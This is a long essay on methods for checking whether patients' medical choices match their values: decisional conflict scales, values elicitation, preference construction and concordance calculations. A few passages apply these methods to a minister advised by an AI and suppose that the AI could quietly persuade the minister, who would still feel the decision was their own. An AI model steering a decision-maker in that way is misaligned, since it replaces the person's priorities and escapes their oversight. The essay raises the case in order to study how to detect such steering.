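One of the 16 statements, "I am choosing without pressure from others," seems to address an adviser's influence directly, but it has very little effect on the total. A patient who strongly disagrees with it and strongly agrees with everything else scores 4 ÷ 16 × 25, or 6.25, far below the cut-off of 25. Even her support score is only 33.3. Measuring pressure therefore requires looking at this answer by itself.

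The answer may not reveal much either. In Pozzar and colleagues' analysis, the pressure statement was the least informative of the twelve they examined. It scored 0.68 for how sharply it separated more conflicted men from less conflicted ones, while most of the others scored between 1.6 and 3.8. When they grouped the answers into agree, neutral and disagree, even very conflicted men were likely to agree that they were choosing without pressure. The support subscale also has low internal consistency, a measure of how far answers to related statements move together. Out of a maximum of 1, it scored 0.57 in that study and 0.42 among Rego's palliative patients, while the full scale scored 0.91 and 0.85.

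The statement may still detect pressure despite these results. It may be a poor measure of conflict because a person can be under heavy pressure and feel certain. Perhaps few of the men were under pressure. Pozzar and colleagues suggest interviewing patients about how they understand the wording, which would help decide between these explanations.

A minister with a confident AI adviser would probably have a low total score whether the advice served the minister's priorities or replaced them. A clear recommendation with fluent reasons makes it easier to agree that one has enough advice, knows the options and feels sure. The low score shows that the minister doesn't feel stuck and will probably go ahead. The statement about pressure might detect an adviser that nags or threatens, because the minister would notice, but people who have been persuaded usually feel that they changed their own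 minds.

The *Ottawa Personal Decision Guide for Two* (Stacey, O'Connor and Jacobsen, 2015) is a worksheet with a more useful pair of questions. For each other person involved, the patient writes down which option that person prefers and whether that person is pressuring them. A minister could fill in a column for the AI. The unscored question at the top of the Decisional Conflict Scale, about which option the person prefers, could also help if the minister answered it before and after the advice. A switch to the AI's preferred option would show that the advice had probably made a difference, but not whether the minister switched because of a new fact or a new view about what matters.

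## Finding out what matters to the decision-maker

To check whether a choice fits someone's values, researchers need a record of those values. That record depends heavily on how they ask about them.

### Values, attitudes and preferences

The woman with the bad knee might tell a researcher that walking without pain is very important to her, which is a value. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) uses the word for anything that matters to a person and bears on a health decision, from dislike of a side effect to religious belief. She might say that surgery would be good for her, which is an attitude, meaning a disposition for or against something. Or she might say she would rather have surgery than continue with exercise and medicine, which is a preference between options. Researchers often blur these terms. *Integrating evidence on patient preferences in healthcare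 policy decisions* cites work that uses "preference", "utility" and "value" interchangeably.

The closer a question is to the choice itself, the less a match between the answer and the choice proves. If the woman says she prefers surgery and then has it, the match shows little more than that she was able to act on her preference. An enthusiastic surgeon could have talked her into both the preference and the operation. A match means more if she said, before meeting the surgeon, that she cares most about walking and doesn't mind a long recovery. But general goals rarely single out one option. Wanting to walk without pain, for example, is a reason to choose either surgery or exercise.

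The knee questionnaire contains both kinds of question. Patients rate seven goals from 0 to 10, and one of the goals is to avoid surgery, which nearly restates the choice. Sepucha and colleagues found that only two goals, avoiding surgery and not being limited in what one can do, still predicted who had surgery after they took the others into account. Each extra point for avoiding surgery went with 19% lower odds of having had it. Patients had typically made their decision 11 months before the survey, so some may have given that goal a low rating because they had already had the operation.

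### Rating and ranking

Importance ratings are the simplest method. The patient gives each goal a number, and she can give every goal a 10. In the survey of 382 patients, 71% gave relieving pain a 10 and 77% gave one to not being limited, so at least 48% must have given a 10 to both. Because of this bunching at the top, called a ceiling effect, researchers can't tell which of the two goals matters more to those patients, or which patients care most.

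The survey also asked patients to name their three most important goals. The table compares those answers with the average ratings. Its last column shows how well the ratings agreed with those from the retest, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Goal | Average rating, surgery / no surgery | Named in top three, surgery / no surgery | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve pain | 9.5 / 8.5 | 97% / 78% | 0.81 |
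| Not be limited in what you can do | 9.8 / 8.9 | 96% / 76% | 0.74 |
| Avoid surgery | 3.9 / 6.7 | not reported / 41% | 0.80 |
| Avoid a long recovery | 7.5 / 8.1 | 28% / 59% | 0.55 |
| Avoid prescription medicine | 6.2 / 5.8 | 44% / 24% | 0.75 |
| Avoid over-the-counter medicine | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14% / 5% | 0.72 |
| Avoid costs | 3.7 / 4.2 | 6% / 9% | 0.72 |

Patients who had had surgery and patients who had not gave almost the same average rating to avoiding a long recovery. But when patients could name only three goals, those who had not had surgery were twice as likely as the others to include it.

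Howard, Bansback and colleagues (2017) had a similar problem with ratings in *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*. They surveyed 810 patients aged 50 and over at Canadian family practices. Patients rated from 1 to 10 how much various things would matter near the end of life, and separately picked the level of life support they would want. Being comfortable, having more time with family and not having a prolonged death each had a median rating of 10. Ratings for living as long as possible were unrelated to ratings for avoiding machines and tubes (a correlation of 0.02), though one might expect people who care more about the first to care less about the second. No rating had a correlation stronger than 0.13 with the life support that patients said they wanted.

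Howard and colleagues suggest that patients may not have realized they might have to give up one thing to get another. A person can also sincerely want both a long life and a comfortable one. Rating both highly is consistent, but the ratings don't help when the person can't have both and someone has to choose.

In ranking, the patient puts the goals in order and each goal's position is its score, which prevents ties. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) notes that people rank the top and bottom of a long list adequately but are less reliable in the middle. Ranking also doesn't show how much more one goal matters than another. In the invented figures from the first section, *w* is how many times worse a serious complication is than relief is good, and surgery is the better choice if *w* is below 15.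 If the woman ranks avoiding a complication above getting relief, researchers learn only that her *w* is above 1, which doesn't settle whether she should have the operation. Ratings don't solve this either, because on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, no rating is more than ten times another unless one of them is zero.

### Points, pros and cons

In point allocation, a patient divides a fixed total, often 100 points, among her goals, so giving more to one means giving less to another. If the woman gives 75 points to avoiding a complication, 15 to relief and 10 to a short recovery, her *w* is 75 ÷ 15, or 5.

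The meaning of her points may be unclear, though. She may have given complications fewer points because she had heard that they are rare, and anyone who then multiplied her points by the odds would count the rarity twice. *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA* (Bansback, Li and colleagues, 2014) describes a decision aid in which people allocate their points before they see the detailed risks and can change them afterwards. Critics also object that dividing up points takes more skill with numbers than some patients have, so Bansback and colleagues replaced the arithmetic with sliders linked to a pie chart.

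In a pros and cons exercise, the patient lists the advantages and disadvantages of each option, or reads a prepared list, and marks how much each one matters. Researchers can subtract the total for the cons from the total for the pros to get a net score, but that score depends on how the writer divides the list. If a decision aid lists infection and blood clots separately instead of together as complications, the case against surgery gains an entry although the facts are the same. In one trial covered by Witteman and colleagues, with 201 women considering hormone therapy, a pros and cons exercise had no effect on how clear the women were about their values or on how well their choices matched those values.

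### Comparing imaginary treatments

In conjoint analysis, researchers infer what matters to a patient from her reactions to imaginary treatments. She sees two unnamed treatments that differ in features such as side effects and recovery time, and rates how strongly she prefers one or the other. After a series of pairs, software estimates the value she places on each feature, called its utility. In the adaptive version, the software uses her earlier answers to select pairs that she should find nearly equal, so she needs to make fewer comparisons. A discrete-choice experiment is similar, except that she picks one treatment from each set instead of rating her preference.

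Suppose one treatment relieves 85 patients out of 100 and seriously harms 3, another relieves 70 and harms nobody, and the woman considers them equally good. Then 0.85 − 0.03*w* = 0.70, so her *w* is 5. She weighs one serious harm as heavily as relief for five patients, and she didn't have to put a number on that trade-off herself.

The estimate depends on the assumption that she weighs all the features. People doing these tasks rely heavily on shortcuts, and a patient who looks only at side effects will seem to have no interest in anything else. The software also can't estimate how much she values a feature that the designers left out. If the woman's main worry is who will look after her husband while she recovers, she may compare twelve pairs of treatments without ever being asked about it.

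These tasks can also be tiring. *Advancing Knowledge of Values-Clarification Processes During Complex Decision-Making Among Older Adults* describes a shorter alternative for people with advanced cancer, best-worst scaling, in which they repeatedly pick the best and worst items from small sets. The seven questions take up to eight minutes.

### Trading years of life

In a time trade-off, the patient says how many years of life she would give up to spend the rest in full health. If the woman expects to live 20 more years and would give up 2 of them to be rid of her knee pain, life with the bad knee scores 18 ÷ 20, or 0.9, where full health scores 1. If she would give up 12 years to avoid living with the effects of a serious complication, that life scores 0.4. Fixing the knee would raise her score by 0.1 and a complication would lower it by 0.5, so her *w* is again 5.

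This works only if she can answer very precisely. If she would give up one year for her knee instead of two, her *w* rises to 11. If she would give up only six months, it rises to 23, and she should decline the operation. If she refuses to give up any time, nobody can calculate *w*, and her refusal may reflect her feelings about shortening her life more than those about her knee.

### Whether the exercises improve decisions

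Many of these methods also serve as values clarification methods, because patients may work out what they want while answering. Witteman and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of 43 values clarification methods. In the 11 trials that counted how many people chose against their stated values, the share was 4 percentage points lower among those who had used such a method (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). In the 14 trials with complete data on decisional conflict, conflict was 0.20 standard deviations lower among those who had used one, or perhaps 3 points out of 100 on the Decisional Conflict Scale, although results varied considerably between trials.

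People were more likely to choose in line with their values after multicriteria decision analysis than after other exercises. In this method, the patient states how much each feature matters, and a program combines her answers with facts about the options to show how well each fits. Witteman and colleagues caution that the advantage may be partly circular. A patient who has just learned that surgery fits her answers best can easily pick surgery, and researchers then count her choice as a match. The aid that Bansback and colleagues built also selects the best-scoring option in advance, so the patient has to change it if she disagrees.

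Exercises that made people face trade-offs did no better than those that didn't. This counts somewhat against the view that ratings without trade-offs are poor evidence of what someone values. But 11 trials could easily be too few to detect a modest difference, and they compared how the exercises affected people's choices, not how accurately the exercises recorded people's values. Many participants in the most influential trials were also making hypothetical decisions, and not every trial checked whether participants knew the facts. Witteman and colleagues still recommend that decision aids include an explicit exercise.

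The lung cancer experiment by Yılmaz and colleagues shows how much can depend on how researchers measure the fit. They asked 282 Dutch adults who had had other cancers to imagine having early lung cancer and a choice between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy, with about equal chances of survival. Everyone read the same information. One group then stated a preference without an exercise, another first ranked six features of the treatments, and a third first compared 12 pairs of treatments in an adaptive conjoint analysis.

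The three groups felt similarly clear about their values, with average scores of 82, 85 and 81 out of 100. These scores were so high that an exercise could hardly have raised them. Concordance was better in the conjoint group, whose members had about 2.4 times the odds of preferring the treatment that fit their values compared with the no-exercise group, and about 1.9 times the odds compared with the ranking group.

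That result is weaker than it looks, because Yılmaz and colleagues devised the concordance measure after collecting the data and computed it differently for different groups. In the ranking group, they took the feature each person ranked first (or second, if survival came first) and worked out which treatment it favored. They did the same for the no-exercise group, but those people ranked the features only after stating their preference. For the conjoint group, they used the feature with the highest estimated utility. The conjoint group may therefore have scored higher because of how the researchers identified each person's top feature, rather than because its members chose better. A fairer comparison would use the same measure of values in every group.

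The exercise did seem to change which treatment people wanted. The conjoint group's average preference differed from each of the other groups' by more than a point on a 0-to-10 scale. Yılmaz and colleagues describe this as a shift toward radiotherapy, but the averages they report show a shift toward surgery.

### Preferences that people build while answering

If an exercise changes what people want, they may have had no settled preference to report. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences as they are asked about them.

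Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran a well-known experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where they offered players two bets. The safe bet gave them 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave them 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. When players chose between them, about half took each. The players also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. About 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet.

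Slovic explains the reversals by arguing that different forms of a question draw attention to different features. Because a price is an amount of money, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually by too little. In a later experiment, reversals of this kind fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like movie passes and restaurant dinners instead of money. Economists who set out to discredit the finding reproduced it. Others later eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but a patient deciding about her knee has none of these.

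Another of Slovic's examples is closer to a minister's work. People compared two road safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programs with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives. Depending on the method, a researcher could conclude that the public puts lives first or that it cares more about cost.

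Health researchers have seen similar effects. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* found that people's views about which treatments are ethical can reverse depending on how researchers ask. Witteman and colleagues' review includes a trial of about 600 adults considering colon cancer screening. People who rated and ranked the features of the tests put more weight on reducing their risk, but the exercise didn't change whether they intended to be screened.

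*Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) argues that nobody can know in advance what they want in every possible situation. People have to work out specific preferences from more basic values, using cues from a world that may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the researcher helps to build preferences that did not exist before. It proposes a "building code" to avoid common faults. One sensible precaution would be to use two different methods and treat the person as undecided if the results conflict.

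### How well answers hold up over time

One reply is that people can improvise their specific preferences and still have stable basic goals. *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that research on constructed preferences overstates how much people construct their preferences, and that inherent preferences are common. Two health care studies offer some support. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* concludes that only a minority of people develop their preferences about states of health while answering questions about them. In the trial *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, seriously ill hospital patients who were encouraged to deliberate wanted similar care to those who were made to answer intuitively.

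Retests also suggest that people's answers are fairly stable. In the knee survey, agreement was above 0.7 for all of the seven goals except a long recovery. But these patients had decided long before, so their views had had time to settle, and people who are still deciding might vary more. Answers to harder questions may also be less stable. *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D* used the standard gamble, in which people choose between living in poor health and a gamble on either full health or immediate death. When 21 people repeated the interview three to four weeks later, agreement was 0.67, and six of them reversed the order of the two worst states of health.

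*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked them three times about six goals. For five goals, including comfort and independence, at least 80% of people gave stable answers about whether the goal was important, but only 61% did for extending life. This is weaker evidence for stable basic goals than it seems, because about 70% to 90% of people rated each of the five stable goals as important at any one time, and a goal that almost everyone endorses will tend to look stable. People were more divided on extending life, the goal that probably matters most in deciding whether to accept aggressive treatment.

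However, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies and found that in 10 of them at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. The changes were associated with patients' health, emotional state and understanding of their prognosis. Some of these changes are reasonable, since a patient who learns that she has only months to live has good cause to reconsider. It is also hard to know whether general goals last longer than specific preferences, because few studies have tracked general goals. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* found only four that did, while most of the others tracked preferences for particular treatments.

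What patients say matters to them can also depend on who asks. In *Reliability and validity of the Patient Benefit Assessment Scale*, older hospital patients often changed which goals they called important from one interview to the next, and their answers were less consistent when a different interviewer asked the questions.

All this makes it hard to choose questions for a leader. A minister who cares about children's schooling and about saving lives will probably still care about both next month, but both opening and closing the schools could be consistent with those goals. A researcher could ask how many weeks of schooling the minister would give up to prevent 100 deaths. The answer might support one option, but it is more likely to change with how the question is worded, who asks it or when.

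## Calculating whether the choice fits the values

Even if researchers knew exactly what the woman with the bad knee cares about, they would still need a rule for deciding whether surgery fits her values. They use several rules, which can produce different results for the same patient. Some rules determine whether one person's choice fits, while others only describe a group.

| Method | What researchers compare | Result | Applies to |
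|---|---|---|---|
| Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice | Knowledge, attitude to an option, and what the person did | Informed or uninformed | One person |
| Direct match | The option preferred and the option received | Match or mismatch | One person |
| Logistic regression | Ratings of goals and the choices of everyone in the sample | Share of people whose choice the model predicts | A group |
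| Rank correlation | A score for values and the choices people made | A number from −1 to 1 | A group |
| Weighted sum | Weights for goals and how well each option meets them | The option that fits best | One person |

### Eight kinds of choice

*A measure of informed choice* (2001), by Theresa Marteau, Elizabeth Dormandy and Susan Michie, introduced the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice for decisions about prenatal screening. The measure uses a woman's knowledge score, a score for her attitude to having the test, and a record of whether she had it. Researchers divide each of these into two categories, which gives eight combinations, only two of which count as informed.

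| | Positive attitude, had the test | Negative attitude, declined | Positive attitude, declined | Negative attitude, had the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good knowledge** | Informed | Informed | Uninformed | Uninformed |
| **Poor knowledge** | Uninformed | Uninformed | Uninformed | Uninformed |

In an invented group of 42 women, 27 acted in line with their attitude, and 18 of those also knew enough for their choice to count as informed. The other nine did what they wanted without knowing enough about it, and the remaining 15 women apparently acted against their attitude.

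Fifteen out of 42 is a lot, but the scoring could explain some of it. Suppose the attitude scale runs from 4 to 28, and the researchers divide the women at the sample's median instead of the scale's midpoint of 16. If most of the women are enthusiastic, a woman who scores 21 may end up in the negative half, even though her answers were well toward the positive end. If she then takes the test, she counts as having acted against her values. Her result also depends on who else is in the sample, because among less enthusiastic women the same answers and choice could have counted as a match.

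The problem gets worse when nearly everyone takes the test. If half the women count as having a negative attitude and only 9% decline, at least 41% must have taken a test they were supposedly against.

Brown, Dormandy and colleagues (2011), in *Impact on informed choice of offering antenatal sickle cell and thalassaemia screening*, studied 464 pregnant women at 25 general practices in two deprived areas of Britain. Some practices offered a blood test for two inherited blood disorders as soon as a doctor confirmed the pregnancy, and at others a midwife offered it some weeks later. About 91% of the women had the test. The median attitude score was 23 out of 24, so Brown and colleagues divided the women at the midpoint of the scale instead of the median. To pass the knowledge test, a woman had to answer more than five of the ten questions correctly.

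Only 31% of the women made an informed choice, and the rate did not differ significantly between the groups. The table shows how all the choices divided, with some figures calculated from the trial's published counts.

| | Women in the trial (464) |
|---|---|
| Good knowledge, choice fits attitude (informed) | 142 (31%) |
| Poor knowledge, choice fits attitude | 275 (59%) |
| Choice does not fit attitude | 47 (10%) |

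Most of the uninformed choices in the trial were therefore due to poor knowledge. Brown and colleagues attribute only 4% of all choices to a clash between attitude and behavior, but that figure leaves out women with poor knowledge, whom the measure already classes as uninformed. The share is 10% when they are included. Women with poor knowledge acted in line with their attitude about as often as women with good knowledge (91% against 88%), so the fit between attitude and choice could not be used to tell whether a woman understood the test.

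The high overall fit also makes it easy to overlook the women for whom fit matters most. Twenty women had a negative attitude to the test, and 12 of them had it anyway. Twenty is too few for a firm conclusion, but if anyone in the trial gave in to pressure or routine, they were probably among those 12. Another 35 women had a positive attitude but did not have the test. The measure puts them all in the same category, although some may have changed their minds and others may not have made the trip, because 15 of the 25 practices sent women elsewhere to give blood.

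Another weakness is that about half the women answered the questionnaire after giving blood, when they had a reason to view the test favorably. An attitude to an option is also already close to a choice, as the previous section explained. So a woman whose midwife had talked her into wanting the test would count as informed if she knew enough facts about it.

Later researchers sometimes dropped the comparison between attitude and choice. In their review of 86 trials, Sepucha and colleagues found that six of the 13 trials measuring concordance used some version of this measure. In a typical version, a patient counted as having made an informed choice if she passed a knowledge test, scored 25 or less on the "unclear values" part of the Decisional Conflict Scale, and could name the treatment she wanted, whether or not it suited her goals. They warn that good results on such a measure may only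 combine two known effects of decision aids, increased knowledge and reduced decisional conflict.

### Matching the preference to the treatment

The simplest calculation, a direct match, scores a group by the percentage of patients who received the option they said they preferred. Sepucha and colleagues found two trials that used this method, and a Danish trial has used it too.

Patients with no preference complicate the calculation. The knee questionnaire study asked patients whether they preferred surgery or nonsurgical treatment, and let them answer "I'm not sure". Suppose 60 out of 100 patients receive the treatment they prefer, 20 receive a different one and 20 are unsure. The score is 60% if researchers count the unsure patients as mismatches and 75% if they leave them out. An aid that persuades unsure patients to name the option they were already going to receive would raise the 60%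 figure without changing anyone's treatment.

Direct matching is good at detecting when something keeps patients from getting the treatment they prefer. If the woman wants surgery but is still on a waiting list a year later, or a surgeon overrules her, her case counts as a mismatch. But a surgeon who persuades every patient to prefer an operation and then operates on all of them will score 100%.

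Matching goals instead of preferences makes the test harder to pass this way. *Leveraging the electronic health record to identify delivery of goal-concordant care* describes an attempt to compare care with goals, using the hospital records of patients with at least an even chance of dying within six months. Researchers sorted each documented conversation about goals into one of four categories: comfort, function, longer life or unclear. Pairs of physicians then read the notes on the care that followed and sorted that care into the same categories. Care counted as concordant if the two categories matched, and as uncertain if either was unclear or missing.

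The physicians agreed on 95% of their classifications of care, which shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but the categories may still not capture what patients wanted. Clinicians wrote the notes at the time, so a patient's memory can't distort them. But a clinician who has misunderstood a patient will record the wrong goal and may then provide care that matches it.

### Predicting choices from goals

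The second half of the Hip/Knee Osteoarthritis Decision Quality Instrument doesn't ask patients whether their treatment fits. Instead, Sepucha and colleagues used logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no result, to work out which goals went with having surgery. The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts who had surgery from the patients' ratings of seven goals, along with details such as their age and which joint was affected.
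2. Use the model to calculate each patient's probability of having had surgery.
3. Count a match if the probability is above 0.5 and the patient had surgery, or if it is 0.5 or below and she did not.

The model uses the odds of surgery, meaning the probability of surgery divided by the probability of no surgery. Each extra point for "not be limited in what you can do" multiplied the odds by 1.58, and each extra point for "avoid surgery" multiplied them by 0.81. Suppose a patient starts with a 50% probability of surgery, or odds of 1. If she had rated avoiding surgery five points higher, her odds would be 0.81⁵, or about 0.35. That is a probability of 26%, so the model would predict that she declines. If she had also rated not being limited three points higher, her odds would be 0.35 × 1.58³, or about 1.4. That is a probability of 58%, so the model would predict that she has the operation.

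By this method, 73% of the 382 patients had the treatment that matched their goals. This is only somewhat better than ignoring goals and predicting surgery for everyone, which would have been right for the 235 patients (62%) who had surgery.

Among patients who had surgery, 18% had goals that pointed away from it, while 41% of those who had not had surgery had goals that pointed toward it. Sepucha and colleagues suggest that some patients in the second group may have the operation later, so a mismatch there could mean that a patient is still waiting or thinking, not that anyone ignored her wishes.

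The cut-off at 0.5 also discards a lot of information. A patient with a probability of 51% who declines surgery counts as a mismatch just as one with a probability of 99% does, although the first patient's odds were close to even. Patients who said they were unsure which treatment they preferred had an average probability of 59%, so the model would typically classify an unsure patient's goals as favoring surgery.

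Another problem is that the model includes factors other than values. Having a bad knee instead of a bad hip multiplied the odds of surgery by 0.35. If a hip patient has a 60% probability of surgery, a knee patient with identical ratings has a probability of about 34%. Both could have surgery for the same reasons, but only the hip patient would count as a match. The effect may partly reflect recruitment, since the researchers selected patients to get at least 100 for each joint and at least 100 for each treatment.

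The weights for the goals come from the whole sample too. Sepucha and colleagues acknowledge that individuals may weigh the goals differently. If the woman with the bad knee declines surgery because nobody can look after her husband, the model cannot account for this unusual reason and may count her as a mismatch.

*Measuring decision quality* (Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues, 2012) uses the same method in a related questionnaire on breast cancer surgery. The paper explains that the score reflects how well the model fits the data and should be interpreted at the level of the group. In its sample, 89% of patients had the operation that the model predicted. Three goals drove the predictions: keeping the breast, removing it for peace of mind, and avoiding radiation. The first two nearly restate the choice between the operations, which helps to explain why the model predicted so well.

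### When the model learns the steering

The most serious problem with regression is that the model's standard for which choice fits a patient's values comes from the choices people actually made. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients, of whom 50 badly want to avoid surgery and 50 do not mind it. At first, most of them choose accordingly. Then an enthusiastic surgeon arrives and talks nearly everyone into an operation. The patients' ratings stay the same, but a model fitted to the new choices would count surgery as the fitting choice for nearly all of them.

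| | Before the surgeon arrives | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery among the 50 who want to avoid it | 10 | 45 |
| Surgery among the other 50 | 40 | 49 |
| Score with a model fitted to the same patients | 80% | 94% |
| Score with the model from before the surgeon arrived | 80% | 54% |

Before the surgeon arrives, the model estimates that patients who want to avoid surgery have a 20% chance of having it, so the 40 who declined count as matches. After the surgeon arrives, the estimate for such patients is 90%. The model therefore predicts surgery for them, so the 45 who agreed to it count as matches and the five who declined count as mismatches. The clinic's score rises from 80% to 94% because the surgeon overrode what patients said they wanted.

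The last row suggests a remedy. Researchers could fit the model to people who chose with good information and no steering, then apply it unchanged to everyone else. Such people are hard to find. In the knee study, the patients who had made their decisions were looking back on ordinary care, in which their doctors may have influenced them. The trial of the decision aid would have been a better source, but Sepucha and colleagues report that too few of its patients chose nonsurgical treatment to build a model.

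Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues cite an earlier study of women newly diagnosed with breast cancer who had seen a decision aid but had not yet met their surgeon. Nearly all knew that the two operations give equal chances of survival, and the same three goals predicted which they chose. This makes it less likely that surgeons created the pattern in the later sample, though it doesn't show that each goal carried the same weight.

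Researchers can also predict which choice each goal should make more likely. In the breast cancer study they expected, for example, that women who wanted to avoid radiation would more often have the breast removed, and five of the six goals they tested were significantly associated with treatment in the expected direction. This check would detect an adviser who had convinced patients that surgery is the best way to avoid a long recovery, because patients with that goal would then choose surgery more often, when they were expected to choose it less. It would not detect an adviser who moved everybody toward surgery by the same amount.

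### Correlating values with choices

Researchers can also test whether people whose values favor an option more strongly are more likely to choose it. They score how strongly each person's values favor an option, such as surgery, and calculate a rank correlation between the scores and the choices. *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy*, a trial with patients considering a heart pump, used this approach.

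Suppose five patients have scores of 9, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and those with 9, 8 and 4 have surgery. Six pairs of patients made different choices. In five of these pairs, the patient who had surgery has the higher score, and in one pair (4 against 6) she has the lower. A common form of rank correlation, Kendall's tau, subtracts the disagreeing pairs from the agreeing ones and adjusts for ties. When nobody shares a score, the formula is:

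tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ √(all pairs × pairs who chose differently)

There are ten pairs altogether, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ √(10 × 6), or 0.52. A value of 0 would mean that scores and choices were unrelated.

With only two options, tau can't reach 1 even if everyone chooses perfectly, and its maximum falls as choices become more alike. In a large sample where a share *p* chooses surgery and no two patients have the same score, the maximum is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)). That is 0.71 if half choose surgery but only 0.31 if 95% do. A clinic where almost all patients have good reason to want the same treatment will therefore have a low correlation, and researchers shouldn't compare it with a clinic where patients are evenly divided.

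The blood disorder trial shows how widely correlation and matching can differ. Counting attitudes as simply positive or negative, 90% of the women acted in line with theirs, but the correlation between attitude and choice works out at only 0.22. Because 96% of the women had a positive attitude and 91% had the test, about 87% would have matched even if attitude and choice were unrelated. A high percentage of matches can therefore be nearly all coincidence, and the correlation can be low even when very few people chose against their attitudes.

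A less obvious weakness of correlation is that it depends only on the order of the scores. In the invented figures from the first section, patients should have surgery if *w*, the weight they give to a complication, is below 15. If a surgeon talks everyone with a *w* below 40 into the operation, patients between 15 and 40 have chosen against their values. But everyone who had surgery still has a lower *w* than everyone who declined, so the correlation is as high as it can be for that split.

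Some researchers have used simpler or more elaborate versions of this method. According to Sepucha and colleagues, one prostate screening trial used a single question about men's concern over dying of prostate cancer, and compared the average answers of men who did and did not have the test. Two other trials used regression to estimate how much of the variation in people's choices their values explained. All of these methods describe groups, so they can't show whether a particular person chose well.

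### Adding up the weights

A weighted sum can be used to assess whether an individual patient's choice fits her values. The patient divides 100 points among her goals, and someone scores how well each option meets each goal. For example, the woman with the bad knee might give 70 points to pain relief and 30 to a short recovery.

| | Weight | Surgery | Exercise and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | 70 | 8 out of 10 | 4 out of 10 |
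| Short recovery | 30 | 3 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |
| **Total** | | **6.5** | **5.5** |

The total for surgery is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3, or 6.5. For exercise and medicine it is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9, or 5.5. Surgery fits her stated values better, so her choice counts as a match only if she has surgery. Unlike the regression, this calculation uses her own weights and doesn't depend on what other patients chose.

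The calculation also shows how close the decision was. The two options tie when pain relief gets 60 points, so the result would reverse if she gave it 59 instead of 70. People's answers can easily vary that much from one month to the next, and an adviser could deliberately shift them that far. A careful researcher would report how far the weights are from a tie, and might treat anyone near it as having no clear best option.

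The scores in the other columns matter as much, and they don't come from the patient. If exercise and medicine scored 6 for pain relief instead of 4, their total would be 6.9 and they would win. Whoever supplies these scores can change which choice counts as a match without changing the patient's values. So can whoever draws up the list of goals. Suppose the researcher adds avoiding complications, on which surgery scores 5 and exercise and medicine score 10, and the woman now gives 50 points to relief, 20 to recovery and 30 to avoiding complications. Surgery then totals 6.1, and exercise and medicine win with 6.8.

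Researchers have several ways to get the weights. *Outcomes associated with matching patients' treatment preferences to physicians' recommendations* describes a measure that derives them from conjoint analysis, in which patients compare imaginary treatments. Unusually, the researchers compared the result with the physician's recommendation rather than the patient's choice. This tests the advice itself, so it could reveal a poor recommendation even if the patient ignored it.

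Other researchers avoid weights and work from a patient's most important goals. In the lung cancer experiment in the previous section, researchers derived an "expected treatment preference" from the feature that each person put first. This shortcut fails when several smaller concerns together outweigh the biggest one. If a woman gives 40 points to pain relief, 35 to a short recovery and 25 to avoiding complications, her top goal favors surgery. But with the scores above, surgery totals 5.5, compared with 7.3 for exercise and medicine.

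*Concordance between influential adverse treatment outcomes and localized prostate cancer treatment decisions* uses a fixed rule instead. Men reported how much influence possible side effects had on their decision. If only bowel problems had "a lot of influence", either removing the prostate or monitoring the cancer counted as concordant. If any other side effect had a lot of influence, only monitoring counted. If no side effect had a lot of influence, every option counted.

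The rule is easy to apply and check, and it classifies each man separately. But it covers only what men want to avoid. A man who worries a great deal about side effects, and even more about leaving a cancer in his body, will count as discordant if he has it removed. A man who says that no side effect had much influence can't count as discordant, whatever he chooses, even if he said so because his doctor never explained the side effects to him.

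### No agreed standard

Researchers have known for years that they lack a common method. Sepucha and Ozanne (2010), in *How to define and measure concordance between patients' preferences and medical treatments*, reviewed 49 studies published up to 2007. The studies differed in how they defined preferences and choices and how they calculated the match between them, and only half based their method on a theory. Sepucha and Ozanne called for clearer definitions and reporting.

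Winn, Ozanne and Sepucha updated that review in 2015, in *Measuring patient-centered care*. They classified studies by what researchers counted as the patient's preference and what they compared it with. For example, a researcher might record which outcomes a patient wants, ask her which treatment she wants, or calculate which treatment her answers favor. The researcher can then compare any of these with the treatment the patient had or intended to have.

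Chua, Berler and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Centered Measures of Goal Concordance in Geriatrics and Palliative Care*, extended this classification to research on older and seriously ill patients. The 63 studies they reviewed contained 67 measures, 44 of them distinct, and they conclude that the field still has no standard against which to check a new measure. Researchers relied only on reports from patients or caregivers of how well the care fit the patient's goals for 37 of the measures. They used a calculation for another 26, and 17 of those calculations were simple matches. None of the measures calculated a preferred treatment from a person's answers, as a weighted sum does.

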